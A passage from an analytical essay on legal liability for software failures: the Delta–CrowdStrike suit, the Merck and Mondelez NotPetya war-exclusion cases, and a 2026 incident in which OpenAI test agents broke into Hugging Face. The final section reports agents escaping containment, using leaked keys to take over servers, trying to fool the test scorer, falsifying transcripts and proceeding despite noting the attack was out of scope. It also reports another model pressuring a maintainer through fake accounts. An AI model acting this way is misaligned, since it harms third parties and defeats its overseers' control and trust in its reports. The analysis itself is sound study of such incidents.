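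Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. It had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. American and United were almost back to normal within three days. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta recovered slowly because its computer systems were old and it refused help. A defendant can argue that the victim made its own loss worse even when there was no attacker.

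CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million, at most 2% of what Delta says it lost, according to the Associated Press's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Delta's choice of claims makes sense given this cap, because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, which means failing to take even slight care.

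Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss on May 16, 2025. These were the results for the claims beyond breach of contract:

| Claim | Delta's argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence | CrowdStrike skipped basic testing and sent the update to everyone at once | Survived |
| Computer trespass | Delta had opted out of automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one | Survived |
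| Fraud | CrowdStrike misled Delta about its product | Survived in part |
| Product liability and unfair business practices | The product was defective and the marketing deceptive | Delta withdrew both before the ruling |

Transportation Today wrote that Ellerbe had dismissed the fraud claim outright, but KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reported that a narrower version, about an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers, survived. KSL's account fits the order better, since Ellerbe rejected the claim only for statements made before the companies signed their contract on June 30, 2022.

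On gross negligence, Ellerbe noted that CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Nuance's customers had no comparable admission to cite. But Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. Delta and CrowdStrike were sophisticated companies, she wrote, and if they had wanted to avoid the rule, "they could have clearly done so". Georgia judges may dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it cannot succeed, so the ruling is little indication of whether Delta will win or get past the cap.

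The trespass claim is the most relevant to AI agents. CrowdStrike had permission to run software on Delta's computers, and Delta argues that it went beyond that permission. A customer could make the same complaint about an agent it had let into its systems if the agent did something its settings forbade. But Ellerbe relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike knowingly accessed the computers without authorization. CrowdStrike's staff at least knew they were sending out an update, while the developer of an agent that chose its own steps might not have known what the agent was doing.

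Delta's case was still in discovery when CrowdStrike (2026) reported to investors on the quarter that ended in April 2026. No trial has decided who was at fault or whether the cap applies.

Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, did worse when they sued it for negligence and public nuisance. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025, and an appeals court affirmed in May 2026. The trial judge relied on a federal law that stops states from regulating airline services, so the ruling would not block similar claims by, say, a hospital's patients.

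CrowdStrike told investors that it had made a small amount of settlement offers to customers and that its insurance would cover all of them. In July 2026, a cyber insurer refused to pay United Airlines for its losses in the outage and argued that third parties had already compensated the airline in full (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

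## Merck and Mondelez: whether a war exclusion covers a stray cyberattack

Merck claimed on its first-party insurance, so it avoided most of the problems that the hospitals faced when they sued Nuance. It only had to show that its policies covered the loss, and the insurers then had to pay unless an exclusion applied. But many of its insurers refused to pay for NotPetya because of the war exclusion, a standard clause that removes cover for loss caused by war or by hostile or warlike action. The courts had to decide whether a clause written with warships and bombs in mind applied to a worm that was probably not aimed at Merck.

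### What Merck had insured

The worm got into Merck's network through a server in its Ukrainian office. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, it infected 10,000 machines in the first 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. Merck said the infection took production facilities offline and disrupted its research and sales, and it claimed more than $1.4 billion.

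Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies for the year that began on June 1, 2017, less than four weeks before the attack. An all-risks policy covers every accidental cause of loss that it does not exclude, while a named-perils policy covers only the causes it lists. Together the policies covered up to $1.75 billion in losses above a $150 million deductible, which Merck had to bear itself. The coverage was divided into three layers, and each insurer had taken a percentage of one or more.

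In the Princeton case, Judge Faber had to consider whether a worm that disables a computer damages property. Merck's policies largely settled that question by defining physical loss or damage to include the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data and software. The insurers did not dispute that this coverage applied to the loss, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae*, which Pastor and Strutt wrote for the National Association of Manufacturers and three other trade groups supporting Merck.

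Merck reported the loss in July 2017. In March 2018, a month after Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack, insurers told Merck that the war exclusion might apply. Merck sued that August, and later that month most of the insurers still in the case at the appeal refused the claim. *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel* (Liberatore, 2023) lists the defendants as 15 insurers and eight reinsurers, which insure other insurers.

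Many of the insurers settled over the next few years. Eight insurers took part in the appeal, with $699,475,000 of cover in dispute, which was their share of the $1.75 billion policy limits, or just under 40%. They might have owed less than that even if they lost, because a $1.4 billion loss would not have used up the full limits.

### The clause and the insurers' argument

The exclusion was one long sentence with four requirements:

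| Requirement | What the exclusion covered |
|---|---|
| Cause | Loss or damage that the action caused |
| Type of action | "Hostile or warlike action", including steps to hinder, combat or defend against an attack, even one that had not yet come |
| Time | Peace or war |
| Actor | A government, whether lawful or merely in control; an authority with armed forces; the armed forces themselves; or an agent of any of these |

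The policy also excluded such losses "regardless of any other cause or event" that contributed to them, according to a presentation by Masters (2022). If the exclusion applied, Merck could not have saved its claim by pointing out that a flaw in Windows also contributed.

The insurers' argument had three premises:

1. The Russian government, or someone acting for it, released NotPetya.
2. Releasing it was a hostile act, because "hostile" describes anything done out of ill will or with a desire to harm.
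3. The exclusion applies to a government's hostile acts in peacetime as well as in war.

If all three were true, the insurers owed nothing. Their evidence of Russian involvement was a report from their consultant, Kroll, which concluded "with high confidence" that people working for Russia had very likely organized the attack. Merck disputed this. The words "in time of peace or war" gave the insurers good support for the third premise. They conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya, so their case depended on "hostile".

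Garrie and Rosen (2019) expected that an insurer could easily show NotPetya was hostile, and thought the real question would be whether a state was responsible. But neither the trial judge nor the appeal judges decided who was behind the attack, because they held that the exclusion did not apply even if Russia was responsible.

### Why the insurers lost

Judge Thomas Walsh ruled for Merck on this issue in December 2021, without a trial. He noted that the wording had hardly changed for years, although both sides knew that cyberattacks had become more common and that some came from states. The insurers could have rewritten the clause to exclude such attacks but had not, so he concluded that Merck was entitled to assume the exclusion applied only to "traditional forms of warfare".

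The Appellate Division affirmed his decision on May 1, 2023. Judge Heidi Currier's opinion relied less than his on the insurers' failure to mention cyberattacks. She wrote that the exclusion "requires the involvement of military action" and rejected the idea that it applied to everything a government does out of ill will.

Under the insurers' definition, the war exclusion would apply to acts that few people would call anything like war. For example, if a foreign customs official destroyed a shipment of vaccines to punish Merck for criticizing his government, the exclusion would apply because this would be a government act done with a desire to harm.

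Under Currier's reading, the phrase "in time of peace" still has a use, because armed forces sometimes attack when there is no war. A navy that shells a foreign port during a border dispute, for example, takes hostile action in peacetime. The word "hostile" is harder to account for, because New Jersey courts try to give effect to every part of a policy, and if "hostile" and "warlike" both mean military action, one of them is redundant. But insurance policies often string together words with similar meanings, so the redundancy is only weak evidence against Currier's reading.

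The burden of proof also favored Merck. A policyholder must show that its policy covers a loss, but an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and if one has two reasonable meanings, they choose the one that favors coverage. The insurers therefore had to show both that their definition was reasonable and that Merck's was not.

Currier thought the clause's meaning was plain. But the rules on exclusions explain the result better than the dictionary does, because in ordinary English "hostile" can mean either unfriendly or belonging to an enemy in war.

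### Flares, convoys and the *Lusitania*

Insurers at Lloyd's of London began excluding war from marine policies in the eighteenth century, and "hostile or warlike action" and similar phrases have appeared in war exclusions since the 1950s. No earlier court had applied one to a cyberattack, so Currier turned to cases about other kinds of loss. These are the most useful of them:

| Case | What happened | Did the exclusion apply? |
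|---|---|---|
| *Vanderbilt* (1920) | A passenger died when a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* | Yes, because a government's navy sank the ship during a war |
| *Stanbery* (1953) | A mine killed an American soldier in Korea | Yes, because armies were fighting, even though Congress had not declared war |
| *International Dairy* (1970) | A parachute flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and set it on fire | Yes, because an aircraft had dropped the flare as part of military operations |
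| *Pan American* (1974) | Hijackers destroyed an airliner after the passengers had left | No, because the insurers could not show that the loss fell within the exclusion |
| *Diamond Shamrock* (1992) | The herbicide Agent Orange harmed American soldiers in Vietnam, and its manufacturer paid to settle their claims | Yes, because the herbicide's only foreseeable use was in the war |
| *Universal Cable* (2019) | Hamas rockets fired from Gaza into Israel caused a company losses | No, because Hamas was not acting as a sovereign power |

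Currier concluded that courts had never applied such an exclusion "outside the context of a clear war or concerted military action". That describes the cases fairly, but they do not show that a bystander is safe from a war exclusion. The *Lusitania* passenger's beneficiaries lost even though they stressed that he was not a combatant. The exclusion also applied to the milk plant, although nobody had aimed the flare at it.

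The flare case is the closest of these precedents to a stray worm, because a military device drifted onto a commercial plant its users had no interest in. The judge found that the flare was part of a hostile act, though it was not designed to destroy anything. If Russia released NotPetya to help its war against Ukraine, the flare case was a better comparison for the insurers than the Merck opinion suggests. Merck could answer that the plant was about five miles from Saigon during a war, while most of Merck's damaged computers were far from the fighting.

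Currier preferred to compare NotPetya with a collision between two merchant ships that were traveling in a convoy because of the First World War. Bad navigation caused the collision. In *Queen Insurance* (1922), the Second Circuit held that a war-risk policy did not cover it, because the war had brought the ships together but had not caused them to collide. Currier thought NotPetya's link to a military objective was similarly weak.

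This comparison is not persuasive. The convoy's ships damaged each other on a peaceful voyage, but the attackers had released the malware to do damage, and it ruined Merck's computers. If the attackers were fighting a war, their weapon caused the loss directly.

### Did the insurers deserve a trial?

*Brief for Amici Curiae Experts in International Law* (Menapace and Kennedy, 2023) makes the best argument against the ruling. Menapace and Kennedy wrote it for five specialists with backgrounds in American defense, homeland security and cyber policy, who asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to take the case and send it back for a full hearing of the facts.

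Their main objection was that Currier had misdescribed the attack. She called it an attack on "a non-combatant firm" that supplied accounting software, "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". But the attackers had little reason to care about the firm itself. They used its program, M.E.Doc, because it was a good route into Ukrainian ministries, banks and businesses. Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, and the White House had connected NotPetya with "the ongoing conflict". On this account, the worm was meant to weaken Ukraine's economy and its ability to pay for its defense, and Merck was collateral damage.

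This objection is strong because Currier's own test required a connection with war or with a military action or objective. The two sides disagreed about whether that connection existed, which was a question of fact. A judge who decides a case without a trial must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the side that would lose. The insurers had a good deal of evidence, so it is hard to see why they did not at least get a trial.

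The ruling is easier to defend if "military action" means the use of armed force, because no evidence at trial could have shown that malware was armed force. DAC Beachcroft's *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023), a law firm's note for insurers, came close to this reading when it concluded that proof of a Russian attack on Ukraine would not have been enough to trigger the exclusion. However, Currier never said clearly that physical force was essential, and she declined to decide which other cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

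Menapace and Kennedy also argued that if a missile aimed at a nearby target had left Merck's computers just as useless, nobody would doubt that the exclusion applied. They added that the United States applies the law of armed conflict to cyber operations carried out during an armed conflict. The four international lawyers who supported Merck replied that "war" and "hostilities" mean armed force between states.

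Neither group's expertise settles what the policy meant. In the Korean War case, a New Jersey court held that "war" in a private contract has its ordinary and realistic meaning rather than a technical one. The comparison with a bomb therefore helps the insurers more than the law of armed conflict does, since a company buying insurance cares whether its computers work and is unlikely to know military law. But the comparison assumes that people classify an attack only by its result, when they also consider the means. A burglar who smashes a computer has not committed an act of war, even though the computer no longer works.

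Joshua Mooney and Judy Selby, lawyers at the firm Kennedys, had earlier complained that Walsh's decision relied on cases from before the internet and predicted that it would "not age well", according to Insurance Journal (2022). They also objected that he had in effect added the word "traditional" to the exclusion, S&P Global reported. That objection was fair, and it applies to some extent to Currier too. The exclusion lists military forces as only one of several possible actors, which suggests that a government might take hostile action without them.

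Tarah Wheeler and Josephine Wolff accepted the result but not the reasoning. In a 2022 article, they thought that NotPetya was an act of war but that Merck was "a noncombatant outside the theater of conflict". Merck's exclusion, however, had no geographical limit. Insurers knew how to write one, since the policy in the Agent Orange case still covered harm that occurred in the United States. A similar term would have preserved most of Merck's claim. At the oral argument, Currier asked how the action could have been warlike when more than 80% of the damage had occurred in the United States. The question has the same weakness, because where a weapon does its damage is weak evidence of whether using it was a warlike act.

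### The insurers' fear of one very large bill

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group for insurers, was more concerned about how courts would treat other exclusions. Liberatore reported that its lawyer, Laura Foggan, told the appeal judges that insurers could not be expected to list every action that a "categorical exclusion" removes from coverage. This is reasonable, since a policy that excludes flooding does not have to mention each river. The court in the Agent Orange case also applied an exclusion that did not mention herbicides. Currier answered that the herbicide had harmed soldiers in a war for which it was made, so nobody had to stretch the exclusion's wording to include it.

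The association also told Advisen, an insurance news service, that insurers rely on this exclusion to protect themselves from "aggregated and uninsurable risk", which means losses that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in any year, and charges each of them $200,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing about $100 million, and its $200 million in premiums will be enough in almost every year. But if the 1% is the chance of a single worm that hits every customer, the average annual loss is still $100 million, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and then owe $10 billion at once, which is 50 years of premiums.

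Insurers face a real risk that one cyber event will cause losses for many policyholders at the same time. *Merck's War Exclusion Appeal Win May Shift Policy Language* (Gross, 2023) quotes a lawyer for insurers who compared large state-sponsored attacks with pandemics. But a war exclusion protects insurers poorly against this risk. CrowdStrike's faulty update hit many companies at once without any attacker, and a worm released by criminals could do as much damage as one released by a government. The risk of simultaneous losses is a good reason for an insurer to limit its total exposure, but a much weaker reason for a court to decide that "hostile" means unfriendly.

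Pastor and Strutt replied that other wording had long been available to the insurers. CL380, a standard clause from 2003, excludes loss from the use of a computer or malicious code "as a means of inflicting harm". Some of Merck's other insurers had put cyber exclusions in their policies, but the eight in the appeal had not.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because CL380 would also have excluded malware from ordinary criminals, which these insurers had agreed to cover. An insurer could sensibly want to cover attacks by criminals but not by governments. But it could have written that into the policy, which was Walsh's point. Pastor and Strutt also called the industry's later rewording of its war exclusions "a tacit admission" that the old ones did not cover NotPetya. It may have been, but people also clarify contracts to avoid another lawsuit.

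The insurers' own conduct is more revealing, though not conclusive. In United Policyholders' *Merck's $1.4 billion cyberattack claim*, Nick Insua, a lawyer on the policyholders' side, said that insurers had "routinely" paid NotPetya claims from companies with smaller losses. If he was right, insurers did not treat the exclusion as an obvious bar to every NotPetya claim, though they may have decided that small claims cost less to pay than to fight. Pastor and Strutt quote Tracie Grella, the head of cyber risk insurance at AIG, who said in 2019 that the company knew of no NotPetya claim "that's been denied", although an AIG company had by then reserved its right to refuse Merck's claim.

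Finally, the trade association suggested that a large and sophisticated policyholder should not get the same help from the courts as a homeowner. Pastor and Strutt objected that identical words would then mean different things in different policies, and that judges would have to assess each customer's sophistication before interpreting a standard clause. They added that a company can be expert in making medicines without being expert in insurance. Pastor and Strutt had the stronger argument, because the insurance industry wrote the exclusion without Merck.

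The result in Merck's favor is defensible because insurers must write exclusions clearly, but the opinion's description of NotPetya as unconnected with any conflict is much harder to defend.

### Cover for an act "directed at" the insured

Merck's policies also covered lost income and extra costs when its computers stopped working without physical damage, but only if the failure was the direct result of "a malicious act directed at the NAMED INSURED". An accidental victim would have trouble meeting that condition. Merck's most natural answer to the war exclusion was that it was a bystander, but that answer would imply that the attack was not directed at Merck.

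In United Policyholders' *Victory for Pharma Giant Merck in NotPetya Cyber Attack Suit*, a policyholder-side commentator defended the ruling partly because the damage did not come from "a warlike attack directed at the policyholder". The war exclusion did not require an attack to be directed at the policyholder, but the cover for computer failure did. An insurer could therefore have quoted the comment as a reason not to pay under that cover.

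Merck could have argued that an attacker directs an act at a company by sending malicious code to its computers, even if he does not know or care who owns them. Its internal report described the attackers as having "directed malicious versions" of M.E.Doc to the program's existing customers, and Merck was one of them. Courts read grants of cover broadly, so this argument might have succeeded. But Merck, as the policyholder, would have had the burden of proving that its loss fell within the cover.

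The argument would be much weaker for a company like Heritage Valley. The worm spread there through another company's network after its release, and the attackers sent nothing to Heritage Valley themselves.

The courts did not have to interpret these words because the insurers accepted that the policies covered Merck's loss unless the war exclusion applied. The insurers may have seen little to gain from disputing this, since NotPetya had corrupted data and the policies treated that as physical damage.

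The same wording could leave a company without cover for a runaway AI agent. If an agent entered a stranger's network while trying to finish a task and the network had to shut down, there might be no malice and no chosen victim. The company would then need other cover, perhaps for corrupted data. But the war exclusion would not bar a claim unless a government or its armed forces were behind the agent.

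### Mondelez v. Zurich

The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with one insurer, Zurich. The Irish Times' *Mondelez sues Zurich over 100m cyberhack insurance claim* reports that Mondelez said in court papers that NotPetya had hit it twice and left 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops "permanently dysfunctional". Its property policy covered physical loss or damage to data and software, including from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". The quoted wording, unlike that of the computer-failure cover in Merck's policies, did not require anyone to have directed the code at the policyholder.

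Mondelez claimed about $100 million, a little over half of the loss it had reported to investors. According to Mondelez, Zurich at first handled the claim in the usual way and promised an interim payment of $10 million. In June 2018 Zurich refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war", as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Mondelez sued in an Illinois state court that October.

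Levine and Ellis (2019), in *Zurich Invokes War Exclusion in Battle Over Coverage for NotPetya Attack*, remarked that Zurich invoked the exclusion even though Congress had not declared war since the time of Pearl Harbor. The lack of a declaration is not a good legal objection, because the clause applied in peacetime and courts had enforced war exclusions over Korea and Vietnam without one. Mondelez's better argument was the one Merck used, that a hostile act in such a clause must involve military action. Zurich's promise of an interim payment might also have helped Mondelez, since an insurer that thought the exclusion obviously applied would have had no reason to promise one.

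Mondelez and Zurich settled in November 2022, before the Illinois court had decided what the exclusion meant, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation*. Zurich still had a stake in the question because it was also one of the eight insurers in Merck's appeal.

### What authority the Merck ruling has

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to decide whether Merck's policies covered the attack (New Jersey Courts, 2023), but it never ruled on the question. On January 3, 2024, just before oral argument, three insurers told the court that they had settled (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim*, 2024). The terms are confidential (Claims Journal, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*, 2024), so the public does not know how much of the disputed $699 million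 the insurers paid.

Both sides had good reasons to settle. Merck had won twice but could still have lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the insurers risked a ruling from a state's highest court that other policyholders would cite against them. Eric Stern, a lawyer quoted in InformationWeek's *Merck's Cyberattack Settlement*, said a confidential settlement is hard to use as a predictor.

In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2024), the Supreme Court of New Jersey dismissed the appeals with prejudice, so the insurers cannot bring them again. The order left the Appellate Division's ruling in place. Because the Appellate Division approved its opinion for publication, trial judges in New Jersey must follow it, though the state's Supreme Court could still overrule it in another case. Judges elsewhere do not have to follow it, and an Illinois court could have read Mondelez's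 policy differently.

Other courts may well find the Merck ruling persuasive, if only because they have few other decisions to consult. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) called it the first appellate decision on whether a war exclusion applies to a state-sponsored cyberattack. Scott Godes, a policyholders' lawyer, told Gross that other courts would very likely see it as a reasonable interpretation. A lawyer for insurers would stress that Currier limited the ruling to the facts of NotPetya. An insurer could still refuse a claim when, for example, an army uses malware to shut down a city's power during an invasion.

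No later court is publicly known to have applied the ruling to another cyberattack. Chambers' *Insurance Litigation 2024*, a guide for lawyers, cites it for the general rule that courts interpret coverage broadly and exclusions narrowly, which was settled law in New Jersey long before NotPetya. An article on Transnational Litigation Blog, by one of the international lawyers who supported Merck, says the exact question may not come up again because many insurers have since changed their policy wording.

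## Hugging Face, July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into another company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility eight days later.

Most of what the public knows comes from the two companies. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, also investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information before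 publication. Because the transcripts were so long, METR had AI agents do much of the reading, which means some of its counts are estimates.

### A hard test with safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a standard test in which a model has to break into practice software and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, but an unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

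OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had also unintentionally given many of them tasks that may have been impossible. In its later technical report, OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules.

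Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI did not include the agents' prompt in its report. A court would want to see the prompt because it would show whether OpenAI had told the agents to leave other people's computers alone.

### Two months of warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal software service on May 12, asking other agents for a file. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the service became an unauthorized message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet without permission. That day others got into strangers' Hugging Face accounts, using access keys the account holders had accidentally published, and created a repository on the site. An internal team noticed the message board and some of the unauthorized internet access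 at about that time. OpenAI has no evidence that the use of these accounts led to the July break-in six weeks later.

On June 27 a security alert led staff to agents that were taking ExploitGym and using the board to move around OpenAI's network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the software service, and staff then found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

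OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or what it meant. This is a weak excuse in a negligence case, because courts generally treat what employees learn at work as known to the company. The earlier escapes made a later and worse one easier to foresee, much as spectators climbing on the bulldozers in *Richardson v. Ham* made the later harm there easier to foresee. OpenAI could answer that none of the earlier escapes in its report involved an attack on another company's servers.

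### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that week. METR estimates that about 1,200 of them found a new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On July 9 agents took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. The next day one of them found 14 more published access keys belonging to Hugging Face users. At 04:38 UTC on July 11 agents obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's own servers, and by that evening they were running commands on several. They had administrator access to parts of its network by July 12 and were copying its source code early on July 13. Hugging Face cut off their access that day, Dubach notes in an analysis of the incident. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*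 (2026) records the last action at 14:14 UTC, about 58 hours after the agents obtained the first secrets.

Hugging Face gave its account of the damage in that timeline and in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which it published before it knew who the attacker was. OpenAI's technical report covers some of the same ground:

| | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
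| Scale | About 17,600 recovered actions, July 9–13 | Agents ran code on 41 production servers and fully controlled at least one |
| Customers' data | Five datasets, apparently all connected with ExploitGym or a related test, and some records of searches | Some private data, including a 731 MB file for the related test |
| Credentials | Several that its services used | Credentials for its cloud accounts, private network, code storage and staff messaging |
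| Software | Public models and published software unaltered | Agents downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code that never took effect |

The two accounts are compatible. Hugging Face focused on how the break-in affected its customers, while OpenAI described more of what its agents did inside Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI's additional disclosures are credible because it had an incentive to disclose less.

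Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It also reported the intrusion to the police. The Morris worm caused similar clean-up work, but it did not copy anyone's private data.

The agents also used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI, and they attacked OpenAI itself. By July 19 they had administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

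### What the agents were trying to do

Both companies first thought the agents had broken in to steal the answers to the test, but METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

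Under either explanation, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also suggested that the models did not know they were hacking and may not have considered their work cheating.

The agents' reasoning, which OpenAI published a month later, contradicts that suggestion. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and "potentially outside intended scope", but then cited its goal. Another noted that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. METR also found agents that joined the attack despite recognizing that it was out of scope.

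These notes make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the agents misunderstood where the test ended. But no employee seems to have read the notes at the time, so they do not prove that anyone at OpenAI had a guilty mind.

### Who detected it, and when OpenAI knew

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. When the company announced the attack on July 16, it did not know who the attacker was or which model the attacker had used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

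On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about agents in its own network. While investigating, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, according to a chronology that the software developer Simon Willison compiled from an OpenAI conference talk (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on July 21.

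In that first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, took this to mean that OpenAI had detected the attack and told Hugging Face about it. OpenAI's later chronology shows that the alert concerned other activity, six days after the attack had ended.

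The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened one of the suits against OpenAI, slightly overstates Hugging Face's role in the discovery. It alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert started the investigation, and Hugging Face's answers then made the connection clear. The complaint also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

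### Other intrusions in 2026

Three other developers disclosed that their models had entered real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies.

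The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in July. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. The institute reported no resulting harm. When it repeated the scenario and told the model that the target was real, the model attacked just as often.

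Anthropic's four cases resemble that of the researcher whose worm gets out through a badly configured cable, because a human mistake made them possible. OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier meant to contain them. OpenAI had already seen them get past its controls, which weakens the excuse that it had a barrier in place. Now that these incidents have been disclosed, a break-in is foreseeable for any developer that runs such a test.

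### Compared with a worm

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab". One difference is that a worm copies itself onto its victims' computers, whereas OpenAI started its agents in batches and information spread between them. After one agent worked out how to extract secrets from a Hugging Face server, hundreds were using the method within hours, according to a METR statement that Forlini quotes. More agents joined after OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11.

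Unlike Morris, OpenAI therefore always controlled how many agents could take part in the attack, but it did not know what they were doing.

The agents also chose the target. Morris's worm followed the addresses it found on infected machines, and people picked the targets of Stuxnet and NotPetya. OpenAI had assigned its agents practice software, but they inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material. This is excess in kind, which worms rarely produce. Hugging Face was therefore a target, unlike Merck, which was a bystander. If Hugging Face had a policy like Merck's, an insurer would find it hard to deny that the agents' acts were "directed at" the company, and would more likely argue that they were not "malicious".

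Morris and the makers of Stuxnet wrote limits into their worms, but those limits were too loose. OpenAI relied mainly on a barrier around its agents. The barrier failed because the agents searched it for gaps, whereas none of the worms looked for ways around its maker's restrictions.

OpenAI also had safeguards it was not using. In tests after the incident, its standard product instructions and software made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it developed that monitoring after it knew what to look for, so the real benefit may be smaller. But the missing monitoring is harder to excuse than the missing filters, because OpenAI had to turn off the filters to measure what the models could do, while staff could have watched the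 agents without affecting the results.

Morris intended to enter other people's computers, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's. OpenAI instructed its agents to break into practice software that it was entitled to attack, so the researcher with the leaking network is a closer comparison than Morris. The warnings in May and June are evidence of recklessness, but the federal offense of reckless damage also requires intentional entry.

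An agent that runs on its developer's computers is much easier to stop than a worm, as long as the developer is paying attention. Administrators had to remove the Morris worm from one machine after another, and nobody could recall the copies of Stuxnet. Hugging Face could expel the agents from its own network, but other agents went on attacking OpenAI's systems for six more days. METR found that many agents' runs had ended on July 12, but could not establish why. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the agents centrally. It began shutting down the tests less than six hours after the July 19 alert, and by July 25 it had ordered all use of the research model to stop.

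Unlike NotPetya's victims, Hugging Face also had a known and solvent company to hold responsible. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI even without an admission, because it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

Proving exactly what happened could be harder, because OpenAI holds most of the records and the agents tampered with some of them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. A plaintiff would want an independent expert to check that claim, since the case might depend on those logs as much as the history of Stuxnet depends on the log each copy carried.

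### Agents that copy themselves

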